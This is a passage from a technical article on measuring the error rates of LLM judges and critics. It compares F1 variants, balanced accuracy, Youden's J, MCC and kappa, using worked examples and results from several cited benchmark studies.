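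The sign change also occurs in these results. On Gemma's biology answers, Mistral Large had a FAR of 65.2% and an FRR of 25.4%, a clear acceptance bias. At those rates, the excess turns negative once more than about 72% of the answers are correct. Gemma's true accuracy was above that, so Mistral Large's estimate of 69.9% was too low.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* acknowledges that features such as length and style can affect a judge's error rates. Its poster suggests estimating the rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group's result, and averaging the corrected results. This helps if evaluators know which features matter and have enough labels in each group.

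Labels are often too scarce even without such groups. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labelled examples of one class in its data on film recommendations, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero. Correction can also make rankings of models less accurate. When GPT-4.1 compared six chatbots, the raw scores gave exactly the right order in 86% of trials and the corrected scores in only 46%. With four times as many calibration labels, the corrected scores did better than the raw ones, at 75% against 61%. For two weaker judges, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, correction helped even with the smaller calibration set.

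Evaluators with a limited number of human labels could skip the critic and estimate accuracy directly from the labels. Using the labels to correct an even-handed critic can give a more precise estimate only if the critic's error rates are below about 15%, even when it can judge unlimited items. Neither E nor L is accurate enough at any base rate. None of the seven judges tested on chatbot comparisons was accurate enough either, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

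### Label balance in a judge's examples

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) uses both error counts and excess acceptance to argue that a judge's prompt can make it lenient but not harsh. A video model answered questions from two benchmarks, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, then compared those answers with reference answers after reading four worked examples, each with a Yes or No verdict. Of the four sets of examples used, one had one Yes, two had two, and one had three.

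Ahmad and colleagues used the same 200 answers per benchmark throughout and changed only the examples. Two people labelled the answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements. Under the final labels, 113 of the NExT-QA answers (56.5%) are correct and 87 are flawed, while 127 of the MSVD-QA answers (63.5%) are correct and 73 are flawed. We can use these totals to convert the published counts into error rates.

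| Benchmark | Yes verdicts in the examples | Excess (points) | False acceptances : false rejections | FAR | FRR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **NExT-QA** | 1 of 4 | +1.5 | 33 : 30 | 37.9% | 26.5% |
| | 2 of 4 (set S4) | −1.0 | 40 : 42 | 46.0% | 37.2% |
| | 2 of 4 (set S5) | −1.5 | 33 : 36 | 37.9% | 31.9% |
| | 3 of 4 | +29.5 | 66 : 7 | 75.9% | 6.2% |
| **MSVD-QA** | 1 of 4 | +0.5 | 31 : 30 | 42.5% | 23.6% |
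| | 2 of 4 (set S4) | −2.0 | 35 : 39 | 47.9% | 30.7% |
| | 2 of 4 (set S5) | +2.5 | 32 : 27 | 43.8% | 21.3% |
| | 3 of 4 | +19.5 | 52 : 13 | 71.2% | 10.2% |

The jump with three Yes verdicts is real, because the answers and labels were the same under every prompt and the base rate therefore cannot explain it. Compared with the average of the two balanced sets, the FAR rose by 34 points and the FRR fell by 28 on NExT-QA, while on MSVD-QA the FAR rose by 25 points and the FRR fell by 16.

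Under the other prompts, the judge makes nearly equal numbers of false acceptances and false rejections, and Ahmad and colleagues describe it as well calibrated to human consensus. The error rates don't support this description. The FAR is higher than the FRR in every row, by 6 to 11 points on NExT-QA, which could be chance with so few answers, and by 17 to 23 points on MSVD-QA, which is less likely to be chance. The counts are nearly equal because more than half of the answers are correct. If only a quarter of the NExT-QA answers had been correct, the judge with one Yes example would have overstated accuracy by about 22 points at the same error rates.

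The match with human consensus also depends on how Claude Opus 4.7 settled disagreements between the annotators. It sided with the more lenient annotator, and NExT-QA had 30 disagreements. If it had sided with the stricter annotator on all 30, the human acceptance rate would have been 41.5%, and the acceptance rate of the judge with one Yes example would have been 16.5 points higher than that.

Correcting the inflated scores does not help much here. On the full NExT-QA test set, the judge with three Yes examples accepted 82.2% of answers. The Rogan-Gladen estimate from the rates above is about 35%, but because J is only 0.18, the uncertainty in the two error rates alone gives a margin of more than 30 points either way. With one Yes example, the judge accepted 57.4%, and the corrected figure is 55%, plus or minus about 18 points.

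The evidence partly supports the claim that the effect runs in only one direction. If three No verdicts had made the judge harsher, its FAR should have been lower and its FRR higher than with balanced examples, but the FRR was slightly lower on both benchmarks. With 200 answers, a drop in acceptance as large as the jump would have been obvious, but a drop of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed. The evidence also comes from only one set of examples skewed each way, and the set skewed towards Yes had a different mix of question types. Ahmad and colleagues limit their claim to the range they tested, and a prompt with four No verdicts might still make the judge harsher.

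Their runs with a single example are less clear. On NExT-QA, a Yes example raised the acceptance rate from 55.1% without an example to an average of 61.0%, and a No example left it at 55.9%. On MSVD-QA, a Yes example barely changed the rate, from 77.7% to 78.4%, but a No example lowered it to 71.0%. The MSVD-QA drop is a reason to doubt that the effect can only inflate scores, but it does not prove that No examples make the judge harsher, because the video model also saw the examples in these runs and its answers may have changed as well as the verdicts.

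## The different scores called F1

Studies of critics use the name F1 for at least four different scores. The same critic can get very different values depending on which one is used, and only one is independent of the base rate, π.

The ordinary F1 combines precision and recall for whichever class the evaluators call positive. Precision is the share of the critic's positive verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of positive items that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that falls closer to the lower one than to the higher when they differ. In terms of counts, F1 = 2 × true positives ÷ (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives).

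If "correct" is the positive class, the true positives are a share π × TPR of the whole set, the false positives a share (1 − π) × (1 − TNR), and the false negatives a share π × (1 − TPR). Substituting these shares gives:

correct-positive F1 = 2π × TPR ÷ [π × (1 + TPR) + (1 − π) × (1 − TNR)]

If "flawed" is the positive class, the two classes change places:

flaw-positive F1 = 2(1 − π) × TNR ÷ [(1 − π) × (1 + TNR) + π × (1 − TPR)]

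Macro-F1 is the plain average of these two scores. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of TPR and TNR, and doesn't involve precision at all:

balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR ÷ (TPR + TNR)

The table applies all four to Critics L and E and to the two constant verdicts.

| π | Critic | Correct-positive F1 | Flaw-positive F1 | Macro-F1 | Balanced F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **0.9** | L (FAR 40%, FRR 5%) | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
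| | E (FAR 20%, FRR 20%) | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| | Accept everything | 0.95 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
| | Reject everything | 0 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0 |
| **0.5** | L | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| | E | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| | Accept everything | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| | Reject everything | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

At π = 0.9, E's F1 is 0.88 if correct items are the positive class and 0.44 if flawed items are. Out of 1,000 items, E accepts 740, of which 720 are correct, and rejects 260, of which only 80 are flawed.

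At π = 0.5, L has a slightly higher correct-positive F1 than E, although it makes 25 more mistakes per 1,000 items. L accepts 75 more correct items than E, which raises its F1 by more than the extra mistakes lower it. E rejects 100 more flawed items than L, but the correct-positive formula leaves out correctly rejected items. Collot and colleagues call this omission of true negatives a fatal flaw in F1 for choosing judges.

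The choice of score can decide which critic wins. L scores higher than E on correct-positive F1 when π is above about 0.46, on accuracy above 0.57, on macro-F1 above 0.63 and on flaw-positive F1 above 0.71. E scores higher on balanced F1 at every base rate.

### What a constant verdict scores on F1

A critic that accepts everything has a correct-positive F1 of 2π ÷ (1 + π). This is 0.67 on an evenly split test set and exceeds E's score when π is above 75%. Its flaw-positive F1 is 0 because it never finds a flaw. A critic that rejects everything has a flaw-positive F1 of 2(1 − π) ÷ (2 − π) and a correct-positive F1 of 0. Both critics have a balanced F1 of 0 because each has one rate equal to zero.

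The feedback on student programs collected by Jain and colleagues, where π is about 0.925, shows how much this matters. These scores follow from the published TPR and TNR figures:

| | Correct-positive F1 | Flaw-positive F1 | Balanced F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Accept everything** | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| **Typical validator** | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| **Minority veto** | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

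Each score has a different winner. The rule that catches nothing comes first on correct-positive F1, much as it did on accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro wins clearly on balanced F1, but its many false rejections put it behind the veto on flaw-positive F1.

### The F1 in ProcessBench

Balanced F1 is probably used in this field because of *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. They define the F1 score as the harmonic mean of a critic's accuracy on the flawed solutions and its accuracy on the correct ones. They chose it because some critics find fault with nearly everything and others find no errors, and they wanted both to score badly.

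Balanced F1 also suits the data, because the share of correct solutions falls from 48% in GSM8K, the easiest of the four subsets, to 24% in Omni-MATH, the hardest. A critic that accepted every solution would have a correct-positive F1 of 0.65 on GSM8K and 0.39 on Omni-MATH, even though it behaved the same way on both. Its balanced F1 would be 0 on both.

The score works as Zheng and colleagues intended, but you can't tell from a low score which of the two failures caused it. The two results below are theirs on GSM8K, which has 207 flawed and 193 correct solutions. A critic got credit for a flawed solution only if it identified the first wrong step.

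| | Accuracy on flawed | Accuracy on correct | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Meta-Llama-3-8B** | 42.5% | 7.8% | 13.1 |
| **Qwen2.5-Coder-7B** | 7.7% | 100% | 14.3 |

Meta-Llama-3-8B reported errors in 178 of the 193 correct solutions. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B accepted all 193 but located the error in only 16 of the 207 flawed ones. A reader who saw only their F1 scores would think they were equally poor critics that failed in similar ways.

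The same results show a milder version of this in better models. On the OlympiadBench subset, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B both score 46.7. Llama-3.1 accepted 69.9% of the correct solutions and Llama-3.3 accepted 94.1%, but Llama-3.1 was about four points better at locating errors.

Later authors have not settled on a name for ProcessBench's score. *GPRM* (2026) calls it simply an F1 score. *MPBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "negative F1", which would be flaw-positive F1, and averages that with ordinary F1 to make its own score, a macro-F1. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes ProcessBench's score as a harmonic mean of two accuracies and another benchmark's as an arithmetic mean of two F1 scores. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "balanced F1" and says in a footnote that it is the same as ProcessBench's F1. *Pessimistic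 Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) also uses "balanced F1", and defines TPR and TNR beside it.

### What newer critics score

The two small models in the table date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current critics. Even then, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 93.2 on GSM8K, with 88.9% accuracy on flawed solutions and 97.9% on correct ones.

Hard2Verify is a harder test with stronger critics. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent competition problems, most of which ask for proofs. On the task modelled on ProcessBench, GPT-5 had a balanced F1 of 69.7, gpt-oss-120B 60.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.5 and GPT-4.1 21.3. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 37.3, down from 78.3 on ProcessBench. Both scores are balanced F1, so a change in the base rate can't explain the drop.

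Pandit and colleagues also publish balanced accuracy, the plain average of TPR and TNR, and the two scores have a simple relation:

balanced F1 = balanced accuracy − (TPR − TNR)² ÷ (4 × balanced accuracy)

The gap between a critic's two rates therefore lowers its balanced F1, and a large gap lowers it much more than a small one. With both scores in hand, one can solve for the size of the gap and recover the two rates. Three critics with almost the same balanced F1 turn out to be quite different:

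| | Balanced F1 | Balanced accuracy | The two rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **gpt-oss-20B** | 45.3 | 46.1 | 52% and 40% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 45.4 | 54.2 | 76% and 32% |
| **ByteDance Seed-OSS-36B** | 45.2 | 59.2 | 88% and 30% |

The formula squares the gap between the two rates, so the score doesn't show which rate belongs to which class. Pandit and colleagues give part of the answer when they report that the weaker critics fail because they mark nearly every step as correct.

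For the stronger critics, the answer may depend on the task. When GPT-5 judged whether a whole solution was correct, without having to locate the error, its two rates were about 94% and 86%. The published scores correspond to whole numbers of solutions if 42 of the 200 are correct. GPT-5 would then have accepted 36 of the 42 correct solutions and rejected 148 of the 158 flawed ones, so its error rate would be higher on correct work. These counts are a reconstruction, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* lists 163 invalid proofs for the same benchmark, so the labels may have changed between versions. With only about 40 correct solutions, the difference in error rates could also be chance.

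### Similar F1, different errors

Dücker and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on this problem because they use newer models and publish intervals. Their verifiers read the files an AI agent produced and the actions it took, then decide whether each item on a checklist is met. The main test set, BankerVerifierBench, has 2,464 checklist items from 24 investment-banking tasks. Two bankers labelled each item independently, agreeing on 92.1%, and a senior reviewer settled the rest. By these labels, 66.3% of the items are met.

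The study reports flaw-positive F1, with "unmet" as the positive class. Always answering "met" scores 0, and always answering "unmet" scores 0.504. On a second test set, drawn from personal-productivity tasks in an environment called OpenClaw, 59.6% of the items are unmet and always answering "unmet" scores 0.747, so Dücker and colleagues warn against comparing F1 across the two sets.

They ran most verifiers three times on each set. To compare two verifiers, they resampled the 24 tasks 10,000 times, keeping the two verifiers' results on each task together, and computed 95% intervals for the differences. An appendix reports the two kinds of error separately. The table converts the published counts into rates, treating "met" as correct.

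| Verifier and model | Test set | Flaw-positive F1 | FAR | FRR | Balanced F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Gandalf, Gemini 3 Flash** | Banking | 0.864 | 13.8% | 6.8% | 0.90 |
| **Gandalf, GPT-6.1-Sol** | Banking | 0.849 | 2.7% | 16.3% | 0.90 |
| **Archipelago, Gemini 3 Flash** | Banking | 0.852 | about 12% | 9.6% | 0.89 |
| **Agent-as-a-Judge, Gemini 3 Flash** | Banking | 0.702 | 35.6% | 9.7% | 0.75 |
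| **Archipelago, Gemini 3 Flash** | OpenClaw | 0.842 | 2.5% | 50.2% | 0.66 |
| **Agent-as-a-Judge, Gemini 3 Flash** | OpenClaw | 0.827 | 20.6% | 18.6% | 0.80 |

The clearest case is Gandalf, the team's own verifier, run with two different models. Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-6.1-Sol changed F1 by only −0.015 (interval −0.044 to +0.013), but per pass over the test set, the verifier made 92.3 fewer false acceptances (71.0 to 116.0) and 155.0 more false rejections (109.0 to 200.3). Balanced F1 also barely changed, even though the verifier's bias switched from acceptance to rejection.

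Archipelago, which grades extracted text instead of opening the files, differed from Gandalf by −0.012 in F1 (−0.034 to +0.006). It made 44.7 more false rejections per pass (20.0 to 67.3), while the difference in false acceptances was too uncertain to show which verifier made more. Both verifiers still have a higher FAR than FRR, so the extra false rejections do not reverse the asymmetry.

Agent-as-a-Judge made 181.3 more false acceptances per pass than Gandalf (122.7 to 247.7). Its F1 was also lower, at 0.702 against 0.864, so a reader of the F1 scores would at least have known that something was wrong.

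An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that two verifiers have equal F1. The interval for GPT-6.1-Sol is also consistent with a real loss of 0.04. The intervals are not corrected for the number of comparisons, and there are only 24 tasks with one agent attempt each. A correction would probably not remove the differences in false rejections, which are large relative to their intervals. It is less clear whether those differences would hold for other agents' work.

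In a separate experiment that changed one thing at a time, adding written guidance about banking conventions to Gandalf's prompt made the verifier stricter: it answered "unmet" 2.2 percentage points more often (1.2 to 3.2). Precision fell by 0.030 and recall rose by 0.024, but the study found no clear effect on F1, so the change in strictness was not visible in the headline score.

On OpenClaw, Archipelago wrongly rejected half of the met items but still had a slightly higher flaw-positive F1 than Agent-as-a-Judge, whose two error rates were both about 20%. Most OpenClaw items are unmet, so even a high rate of false rejection produces relatively few errors and lowers flaw-positive F1 only a little. The two systems differ by 14 points in balanced F1. Dücker and colleagues give no interval for this pair, but a difference of about 50 false rejections among 160 met items is unlikely to be due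 to chance. They suggest reporting both kinds of error alongside F1 when choosing a verifier.

### The case for each score

Flaw-positive F1 makes sense when the critic's job is to find errors. Recall is the share of flaws the critic catches, and precision is the share of its complaints that are justified, which matters to whoever has to read them. A critic that accepts everything gets no credit under this score.

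The weakness of flaw-positive F1 is that false alarms can outweigh missed flaws when flaws are rare. At π = 0.9, L catches 60 of the 100 flaws in 1,000 items and raises 45 false alarms, while E catches 80 and raises 180. L has the higher flaw-positive F1, 0.59 against 0.44. The same happens with Collot and colleagues' two safety judges. Judge A caught more violations, but with "violation" as the positive class, its F1 is 0.45, against 0.47 for Judge B.

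Evaluators who care more about missed flaws can use F-beta, the general version of F1, with a beta above 1 to give recall more weight. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) expresses F-beta in terms of the base rate and the two error rates. With beta set to 2, E moves just ahead of L at π = 0.9, by 0.61 to 0.59. The result still depends on the base rate, and evaluators have to justify the beta they chose.

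Correct-positive F1 fits a critic that filters answers. Precision is then the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the critic accepts. But the formula's denominator gives false acceptances and false rejections equal weight, and for a filter they are seldom equally harmful. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) prove that the harms differ when a model writes many answers and a critic picks one that it accepts. If the critic never rejects a correct answer, the chance that its pick is correct approaches π ÷ [π + (1 − π) × FAR] as the number of answers grows. With π = 0.5 and L's FAR of 40%, the limit is 71%. If the critic instead makes only false rejections, the chance approaches 100%, provided it accepts some correct answers.

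Macro-F1 is the same whichever class is called positive, but it still depends on the base rate enough to reverse a ranking of models. Agrawal and colleagues list the TPR, TNR and overall "PRMScore" of several process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution. The published PRMScores are within a point of the macro-F1 calculated by assuming about 85% of the steps are correct. The last column shows the macro-F1 at the same error rates if half the steps were correct.

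| | TPR | TNR | PRMScore | Macro-F1 at π = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Qwen-PRM-7B** | 95.4% | 30.7% | 65.5 | 58.7 |
| **ThinkPRM-7B** | 83.3% | 50.9% | 64.3 | 66.2 |
| **GenPRM-7B** | 52.3% | 73.9% | 50.5 | 62.6 |

Qwen-PRM-7B has the highest PRMScore of the three models, even though it accepts more than two-thirds of the flawed steps. It would have the lowest score on a set with equal numbers of correct and flawed steps.

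Balanced F1 is a sensible choice when evaluators want to rule out one-sided critics. A very high TPR can't make up for a very low TNR, because the harmonic mean stays close to the lower rate. A small increase in TNR raises the score (TPR ÷ TNR)² times as much as an equal increase in TPR. For L, one point of TNR adds about as much to the score as 2.5 points of TPR.

When a critic is very one-sided, balanced F1 can reward locating a few more errors even if the critic wrongly faults many more correct solutions. Zheng and colleagues tested Meta-Llama-3-70B on OlympiadBench with a single answer and with a majority vote over eight. The vote accepted 92.0% of the correct solutions and located 12.0% of the errors, while the single answer accepted only 41.6% and located 20.9%. The single answer had the higher balanced F1, 27.8 against 21.2, although it located only about 59 more errors and wrongly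 faulted about 171 more correct solutions. That ranking would be right only if missing an error did about three times as much harm as rejecting correct work, or if flawed solutions were much more common than they are in this subset. The harmonic mean implies a judgment about the relative harm of the two mistakes that nobody made for this use.

### Base rates and direction

Balanced F1 is the only one of the four scores that can be compared directly between test sets with different shares of correct items, because it depends only on TPR and TNR. The comparison still assumes that both sets contain similar kinds of items.

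The other scores become comparable if evaluators recalculate them at an agreed base rate. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) calls this "calibrated F1" and replaces the test set's class shares in the formula with a stated reference value. *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025) describes a "skew-insensitive" F1, 2 × TPR ÷ (TPR + FPR + 1), which is the same calculation with the reference set at 50%. FPR is the false positive rate, which equals FAR when "correct" is the positive class.

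Even at a fixed base rate, F1 depends on which class is treated as positive. At a base rate of 50%, L scores 0.81 and E scores 0.80 when "correct" is the positive class, but L scores 0.73 and E scores 0.80 when "flawed" is. Two papers that both report a calibrated F1 can therefore rank the same critics differently.

None of the four scores shows whether a critic has an acceptance bias, because critics with opposite biases can get the same number. Swapping TPR and TNR leaves balanced F1 unchanged. L accepts 95% of correct items and rejects 60% of flawed ones, for a score of 0.74, and a critic with those two rates swapped would score the same. Macro-F1 is also unchanged by the swap when π = 0.5.

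The one-class scores lack that symmetry, but critics with opposite error asymmetries can still get the same score. A correct-positive F1 of 0.80 on an evenly split set could come from E, from a critic with a FAR of 42.5% and an FRR of 5%, or from one with a FAR of 5% and an FRR of 30%. Reporting precision and recall separately helps a little. When recall is higher than precision, the critic made more false positives than false negatives, but this compares error counts, not error rates.

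Readers can sometimes recover the direction from a combination of scores. The two one-class F1 scores and π determine both error rates. At π = 0.9, for example, E scores 0.878 on the correct class and 0.444 on the flawed class. For each class, F1 ÷ [2 × (1 − F1)] gives the ratio of right verdicts to all errors, which is 3.6 for accepted correct items and 0.4 for rejected flawed ones. Errors therefore make up 1 ÷ (3.6 + 0.4 + 1), or 20%, of all verdicts, and accepted correct items make up 72%. Since 90% of all items are correct, the remaining 18% are correct items that the critic rejected, so the FRR is 18 ÷ 90, or 20%.

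Authors can spare readers this work by printing the two rates next to the summary score. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) does so for ProcessBench, with separate columns for accuracy on flawed solutions, accuracy on correct solutions and F1. The paper can therefore report that its baseline, an ordinary language model acting as judge, has relatively low accuracy on the flawed solutions and gets worse as the problems get harder.

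## Scores that leave the base rate out, and when to put it back

Like balanced F1, balanced accuracy and Youden's J depend only on TPR and TNR. J comes from W. J. Youden's 1950 article on rating diagnostic tests. The formulas are:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) ÷ 2

J = TPR + TNR − 1 = TPR − FAR = 1 − FAR − FRR

Critic L has a balanced accuracy of 77.5% and a J of 0.55, while Critic E has 80% and 0.60. J is always twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so the two scores rank critics identically. A critic that accepts everything or rejects everything has a J of 0. Finley's tornado forecasts were less accurate than never forecasting a tornado, but their J is 0.52, while the constant forecast has a J of 0.

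Accuracy weights TPR by the base rate π and TNR by 1 − π. Balanced accuracy weights each by one half, so it equals the accuracy the critic would have on an evenly split test set. J, which is TPR + TNR − 1, also weights the two rates equally and so doesn't depend on the class proportions. The sampling noise in both scores still depends on the base rate. If only 40 of 1,000 items are flawed, TPR has half the weight in balanced accuracy but is estimated from only 40 verdicts.

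### The argument for choosing critics by J

Collot and colleagues argue that evaluators should choose critics by balanced accuracy, and they derive this from what a critic does to a comparison between two models:

1. Evaluators use a critic to compare how often different models do something, such as answer correctly or break a safety rule.
2. The rate that the critic reports for a model is FAR + J × the true rate.
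3. If the critic has the same error rates on both models, FAR cancels when one reported rate is subtracted from the other. The reported gap is therefore J × the true gap.
4. A critic with a higher J shrinks the gap less, so evaluators should pick the critic with the highest J.

Suppose one model is right 40% of the time and another 60%. L scores them at 62% and 73%, a gap of 11 points, and E scores them at 44% and 56%, a gap of 12. L's scores are further from the true rates, but for comparing the models this matters less than how much of the 20-point gap the scores preserve.

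Their first example is the pair of safety judges described earlier, where 8.3% of responses were violations. Judge A has a J of 0.61 and Judge B 0.49, although B scores higher on accuracy, F1 and macro-F1. If two models broke the rules in 5% and 10% of responses, the measured gap would be 3.1 points with A and 2.5 points with B. Both J values depend on only 83 violations, so each has a margin of error of about 0.1.

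Collot and colleagues also simulated choosing a judge in 100,000 scenarios, each with three judges and five models whose true violation rates ranged from 1% to 50%. A score succeeded if the judge it ranked first put the most pairs of models in the right order.

| Score used to choose | Best judge chosen | Average loss in pairs ordered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Balanced accuracy** | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
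| **Macro-F1** | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| **Accuracy** | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| **F1** | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

Choosing by balanced accuracy also gave the smallest loss when violations were made rarer in the labelled set, while the loss from choosing by accuracy more than doubled. The main text gives 200 responses per model and 800 labelled examples for these results, but the appendix gives 2,000 of each.

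The simulated judges are not much like real ones, however. Collot and colleagues drew each judge's true and false positive rates at random between 0 and 100%, so about half of the judges were worse than chance and tended to rank the models backwards. J is negative for such a judge, but its accuracy can be high. On a set with 10% violations, a judge that flags 5% of the violations and 10% of the harmless responses is 81.5% accurate, while a judge that flags 90% of the violations and 30% of the harmless responses is only 72% accurate. Much of the advantage of balanced accuracy may come from avoiding judges that nobody would have considered using.

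### Testing the premises

The last step of the argument assumes that a larger reported gap is easier to detect, but detection depends on noise as well as on J. The Rogan-Gladen correction undoes the shrinkage. If *p* is the share of responses the critic accepts and *n* is the number of responses, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the variance of a corrected score as *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*n* × J²), plus terms for the uncertainty in the measured error rates. Noise is lower when the critic accepts close to 0% or 100% of responses, and this can make up for a lower J.

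This changes the result in Collot and colleagues' second example. Judge A flags 25% of violations and 2.5% of harmless responses, for a J of 0.225. Judge B flags 20% of violations and no harmless responses, for a J of 0.20. They call A the better judge, but A would need about a third more responses than B to tell apart two models whose violation rates are both near 20%. B needs fewer responses at every violation rate in the simulated range, up to 50%. In the first example, where the J values were 0.61 and 0.49, the two judges are almost equally good at telling a model with 5% violations from one with 10%.

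The same thing happens with L and E. Although E has a higher J, it needs about 1.7 times as many solutions as L to distinguish a model that is right 88% of the time from one that is right 92% of the time. J is still useful for ruling out very weak critics, because a large difference in J usually outweighs the difference in noise. It is less reliable for choosing between two critics with similar J.

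The argument also requires the error rates to be the same for every model compared, as Collot and colleagues acknowledge. If they differ, the FAR terms no longer cancel, and two equally good models can get different scores. A high J does not prevent this. In Fiedler's biology test, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a higher J than Mistral Large on answers from both Qwen and Gemma 3. But its J was 0.53 on Qwen's answers and only 0.18 on Gemma 3's, a slightly larger difference than Mistral Large's. Fiedler agrees that J is a good basis for choosing judges, but recommends also reporting the difference in J between the models, with a confidence interval. The interval must include zero before one model's error rates can be applied to another, but that alone isn't sufficient.

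The relative severity of the two errors matters less when the aim is only to compare models than when a critic's verdicts decide what happens to individual items. J implies a particular trade-off between them. Among *N* items, one more false acceptance lowers J by 1 ÷ [*N*(1 − π)], and one more false rejection lowers it by 1 ÷ (*N*π). J therefore weights a false acceptance π ÷ (1 − π) times as heavily as a false rejection. This ratio is nine to one at π = 0.9 and one to three at π = 0.25.

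Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, makes this point about medical tests. Smits shows that J treats both errors as equally undesirable only when half the population is ill, although Youden's article states this without that condition. His invented example has three possible cut-offs for a test, with the same error rates in two populations. J selects the second cut-off in both populations. If both errors are equally undesirable, weighted kappa (an agreement score that can weight the two errors differently) selects the third cut-off where 25% of people are ill and the second where 75% are.

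Smits accepts that the weighting can be reasonable. When a disease is rare and a positive result only sends someone to a doctor, a missed case should count for more than a false alarm. He objects to using J by default, because then nobody has decided that the ratio is right.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient and kappa

The main alternative to balanced accuracy is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between the true labels and the critic's verdicts, with each coded as 0 or 1. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) recommends it because accuracy and F1 can greatly overstate performance on unbalanced data. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (Chicco and Jurman, 2023) also recommends MCC over ROC AUC, a common measure for classifiers that output scores.

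The comparison with J is in Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*. They show that the two are closely related:

MCC = J × √[π(1 − π) ÷ (*p*(1 − *p*))]

Here *p* is again the critic's acceptance rate. MCC is lower than J when the test set is more lopsided than the critic's verdicts, and higher when the verdicts are more lopsided. The table also includes Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement.

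| Score | Critic | π = 0.9 | π = 0.5 | π = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **J** | L (FAR 40%, FRR 5%) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| | E (FAR 20%, FRR 20%) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **MCC** | L | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| | E | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| **Kappa** | L | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| | E | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

The case for MCC is that a critic can score well only if four rates are all high: TPR, TNR, the share of accepted items that are correct, and the share of rejected items that are flawed. A high J guarantees only three of the four. In an example from Chicco and colleagues, restated in the terms used here, a critic judges 100,000 correct items and 10 flawed ones. It accepts 90% of the correct items and rejects nine of the flawed ones. J is 0.80, but only 9 of the 10,009 rejected items are flawed, and MCC is 0.03. Chicco and colleagues call J clearly misleading in this case.

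J and MCC measure different things in this example. The critic does separate correct items from flawed ones, as J indicates, but someone reading its rejections would still waste nearly all their time. Chicco and colleagues make the first point about a similar case with an MCC of 0.14, warning against concluding that the classifier is close to random guessing.

They also advise against using MCC to compare results from different data sets. In their invented example, one classifier has a TPR and TNR of 70% on an evenly split set, and another has 80% for both on a set with 5% positives. The second is better on both rates, but its MCC is 0.3, against 0.4 for the first. They recommend J for comparisons across data sets, though MCC is their default for other purposes.

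At a given base rate, the critic with the higher MCC also needs fewer responses to detect a small difference between two models near that rate. This follows from MCC's formula and the variance above, and is why L beats E at π = 0.9. Evaluators who want to compare models could therefore measure TPR and TNR, estimate how often the models are right, and calculate MCC at that base rate instead of the test set's.

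Kappa adjusts accuracy for the agreement that would arise by chance, if the critic kept its acceptance rate but gave its verdicts at random:

kappa = (accuracy − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

When nearly all items belong to one class, chance agreement is high, so kappa can be low even when accuracy is high, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. A critic that misjudges 5% of the items in each class is 95% accurate on any test set, but its kappa is 0.90 when half the items are correct and 0.26 when 99% are. Collot and colleagues add that kappa was designed to measure whether two raters agree, so correcting for chance is unnecessary when the true labels are known.

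### Adding a sign

Like balanced F1, J doesn't show which error rate is higher, because swapping a critic's two error rates leaves J unchanged. The simplest way to show this is to report the difference, FAR − FRR, alongside J. The difference is +0.35 for L, 0 for E and −0.35 for a critic with L's error rates swapped. Readers can calculate both error rates from J and the difference, since FAR = (1 − J + difference) ÷ 2.

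*Verification Mirage*, the May 2026 study of medical self-verification, measures "agreement bias" with both the FAR and a signed index called Bias, which is the excess acceptance defined earlier. Bias is therefore calculated from counts rather than rates, so it changes with the base rate even if the verifier doesn't. A second index, D-Skew, also uses counts, and the revised paper's formula squares the difference, which removes the sign.

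The revised paper gives average results for six models on five datasets. Readers can calculate the FRR from the published balanced accuracy and FAR, and can then use Bias to get an approximate base rate.

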